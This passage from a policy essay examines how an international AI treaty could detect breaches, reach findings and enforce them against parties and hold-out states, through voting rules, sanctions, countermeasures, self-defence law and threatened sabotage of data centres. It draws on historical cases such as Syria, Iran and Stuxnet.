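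| Who makes the finding | Can the accused state block it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A technical body | No, unless it can overrule the body or dismiss its head | Powerful states may reject its authority |
| A majority of members | No, but its friends can vote with it | States may vote by alliance rather than evidence |
| A council that needs consensus | Yes, if it sits on the council | The most important developers' home states judge themselves |
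| The UN Security Council | Yes, if it is one of the five permanent members | A permanent member can also protect an ally |

A veto can end an investigation, but other states can get round it, as they did over Syria's chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for a nerve-gas attack. The next year, parties to the chemical weapons treaty voted 82 to 24 to let the treaty's own organisation identify attackers, which allowed it to later find the Syrian air force responsible for chemical attacks. But the organisation's main penalty was to suspend Syria's voting rights.

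A technical body can establish facts, such as how many chips a site has and how long they ran, without a political vote. In the MIRI draft, either council member could veto the body's decisions and the council could dismiss its head, so it would not be independent. Even an independent body would probably need states to decide on penalties, since few governments would let civil servants make a decision that could start a trade war.

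Governments have argued about such vetoes since the first plans to control nuclear technology. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international atomic authority and insisted that no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union, which expected to lose most votes, refused. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that proposals for a similar AI authority face some of the same obstacles.

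One compromise is to require the consent of every council member except the accused. European states used this rule in 1992 to suspend Yugoslavia from their security conference. But if the United States and China were the only council members, the rule would make each the sole judge of the other. The council would need several more members before either could accept the rule.

A vague red line delays a finding of breach under any voting rule. If the treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and inspectors find one at 3.7 × 10²⁴, there is little to dispute. But suppose the treaty bans systems that improve themselves without human approval, and inspectors find a system that designs its own experiments while an engineer approves them a hundred at a time. The accused government can argue that a human approved everything, and its allies can agree without seeming dishonest.

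Even a fairly clear case can take years to judge and penalise. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed a secret plant for enriching uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006.

Drafters can use presumptions to shorten arguments over whether a breach occurred. The MIRI draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could also treat refusing access as a breach. For unclear cases, they suggest increasingly strong steps, from asking for clarification to temporarily shutting down the suspect chips. The shutdown would be particularly useful because it would stop the run while governments argued about it.

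### Penalties for a party

| Severity | MIRI draft | Middle-power agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest | Closer monitoring or surrender of AI chips | Controls on AI trade |
| Economic | Trade restrictions, measures against assets and visa bans | Targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes |
| Severe | Sabotage by hacking or seizure of chips | Complete economic isolation |
| Last resort | Military action to disable or destroy facilities | Self-defence in extreme cases |

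The middle-power agreement fixes its penalties in advance, so members would have less to negotiate in a crisis, but they would still need a way to agree that a breach had happened. In the MIRI draft, the council decides whether a breach has happened and then chooses the penalty, so the United States or China could block both decisions.

Under the draft, a party would need the council's consent to inspect a suspicious site, but it could attack the same site on its own judgement if it had "credible evidence" that someone there was trying to build superintelligence. It would have to use force only as a last resort, keep it proportionate and publicly explain what would end it. The council would review the attack by consensus, so an attacker on the council could block any criticism. A state that could not get an inspection approved would therefore have more reason to consider an attack.

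General international law gives parties some options even if the treaty provides no penalties. The UN International Law Commission set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts often follow although they are not a treaty. A government is not automatically responsible for what a private company does, but it breaches the treaty if it promised to prevent banned training runs and failed to make a reasonable effort to do so.

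An injured state may then take countermeasures, which means breaking an obligation it owes the wrongdoer in order to make the wrongdoer comply. For example, it could suspend an agreement on landing rights for the other country's airlines. Before doing so, it must normally ask the other state to comply and offer to negotiate. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. They must not involve the threat or use of force, and they must end when the breach does. The articles do not settle how far states that suffered no special injury may take countermeasures too.

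The other parties could also suspend the treaty in response to a serious breach. In a trade agreement, that threat often works because each side wants the other's concessions. But if parties to a treaty on self-improving AI resumed development, they would increase the danger the treaty was meant to prevent.

### The same training run outside the treaty

Now suppose the 5,000 chips are in a state that never joined. Inspectors have no right to visit, and the government has no duty to register anything or explain itself. Coalition members can still compare sales records, study satellite images, question defectors and use their intelligence agencies, but a suspicion they share can still be wrong. In February 2003 the United States presented intelligence to the Security Council about Iraqi weapons programmes, and after the invasion its own inspectors found no stockpiles.

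A hold-out state does not break the treaty by training a model that the members have banned among themselves. Members can take countermeasures only against a state that has breached international law, so they would need to show some other breach. They might argue that the hold-out is violating the general duty to prevent serious harm to other countries, but courts have applied that duty mainly to pollution, and a training run may harm nobody until much later.

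Members can still take unfriendly steps that break no obligation, such as refusing visas, ending aid or withholding chips. Lawyers call this retorsion. Wider trade restrictions are lawful only if members' existing trade agreements allow them. The Security Council could order every state to impose sanctions if no permanent member vetoed the measure.

### Would dangerous AI development justify self-defence?

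The MIRI draft's article on protective actions cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the scale and speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions". The middle-power agreement would similarly treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack.

But Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen. The classic test, from a nineteenth-century dispute over British forces' destruction of the American steamer *Caroline*, requires a need so urgent that it leaves no choice of means and no time to deliberate. A state that has watched a training run for ten weeks has had time to deliberate, and it may also be unable to say whether the resulting system will be dangerous.

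In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor and claimed self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for protective actions, but those strikes show only that states sometimes use force in this way, and many governments considered them unlawful.

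Parties could try to settle the matter by agreeing in advance not to treat such attacks as aggression, as the MIRI draft proposes. That promise would not bind states outside the treaty, and its value among the parties is doubtful because obligations under the UN Charter prevail over conflicting obligations in any other treaty.

The practical objection to a missile strike is more serious than the legal one. The states most capable of building superintelligence have nuclear weapons, and hitting an American or Chinese data centre could start a war that kills more people than most AI accidents would. The strike might also fail, since the developer could have copied the model elsewhere. Someone who thinks there is only a few per cent chance that the system would kill everyone should not accept these risks, though someone who is nearly certain of it might.

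### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not a treaty permits it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that feared a rival's project would start with espionage, then secretly corrupt the rival's training data or bribe an insider to damage the model. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. No state would then try to build a superintelligence, because it would expect others to destroy the project before completion.

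This approach doesn't require a hold-out to sign or a council to vote. In the example, foreign hackers could make the 5,000 chips fail slightly more often, and the company might blame ordinary faults. Secret sabotage like this can slow a project, but it doesn't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. To deter, states have to make clear that they are ready to attack, which gives the target a reason to strengthen its defences.

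Deterrence also depends on verification. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. Otherwise one state might miss a dangerous project, or attack a data centre that was only running chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to allow inspections. They also want data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

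*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence could become dangerously unstable if better surveillance and computer security made secret sabotage and hacking ineffective. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missiles alone, and a state would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

Past sabotage has mostly just delayed nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet cyberattack, which the United States and Israel reportedly carried out, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later installed far more. American hacking did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Most middle powers could not carry out such operations against the United States or China, so a coalition without either of them would have to rely on economic penalties.

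### How often do sanctions work?

In the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues studied 204 cases of sanctions since the First World War and judged that the sanctions had contributed to at least partial success in 34% of them. The rate was 51% when the sanctioning states wanted a modest change of policy, and about 30% when they wanted to weaken a rival's military power or obtain some other major change.

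These figures may overstate how often sanctions succeed. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Robert Pape (1997) re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition and accepted only five. In most of the others, he thought force had decided the outcome, the target had not really given in, or the case was not a proper test of economic sanctions.

Studies of imposed sanctions can understate how well sanctions work, because they leave out targets that gave in to a threat. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) found that American sanctions laws since the 1970s had discouraged countries that depended on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Sanctions rarely worked once imposed because the countries that the threat had not deterred were the most determined or the least dependent.

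An AI coalition could expect a similar pattern. A government that buys its chips from coalition members and earns little from frontier AI may never start a banned project if it knows the penalty in advance. The United States and China depend less on other countries for chips and have more to gain from frontier AI, so the 30% rate for major changes is probably too optimistic for them. Even for a smaller state, a 30% chance of success would give little protection against a weakest-link risk.

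### The minimum powers for enforcement

Suppose that breaking a red line is worth 10 to a government, and that others have a 60% chance of detecting the breach, a 50% chance of then making a formal finding, and an 80% chance of then imposing a penalty. The government has a 24% chance of being penalised, so the penalty would have to be about 42 to deter it. If the chance of detection rose to 90%, a penalty of 28 would be enough, and if the chance of a finding rose to 90% instead, 24 would be enough. But no penalty would deter a government that could veto the finding.

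Reforming the vote can therefore achieve as much as better technology, and it costs less than developing that technology. But the reform may be harder to get, because the states with the most to fear from a finding of breach would have to agree to it.

| Stage | Powers needed against a party | What a hold-out adds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A complete chip register, access for inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and a deadline for reporting incidents | Shared intelligence and sales records from all the main chip suppliers |
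| Judgement | Inspections and findings that the accused cannot block, with refusal of access counting as a breach | An agreed standard of evidence for acting against a state that has broken no treaty |
| Penalty | A power to halt the suspect run at once, and economic penalties that begin unless a large majority stops them | Lawful trade and chip restrictions, and help for members that suffer retaliation |

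Enforcing a treaty against one of its parties does not require military force. If inspectors can measure compliance with its limits, the treaty could work through inspections, temporary shutdowns and economic penalties, as long as its members preferred staying in to withdrawing. For red lines that leave little physical evidence, parties would detect only some breaches even with these powers, and they would have to decide whether that was enough to justify their own restraint.

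The same economic pressure may work on a hold-out that depends on the coalition for chips and trade, but it may fail against one that already has enough chips and can bear the losses. The coalition would then have used every lawful means available without the Security Council. It could keep up the pressure and prepare for the harm, or attempt sabotage and accept the risk of war.
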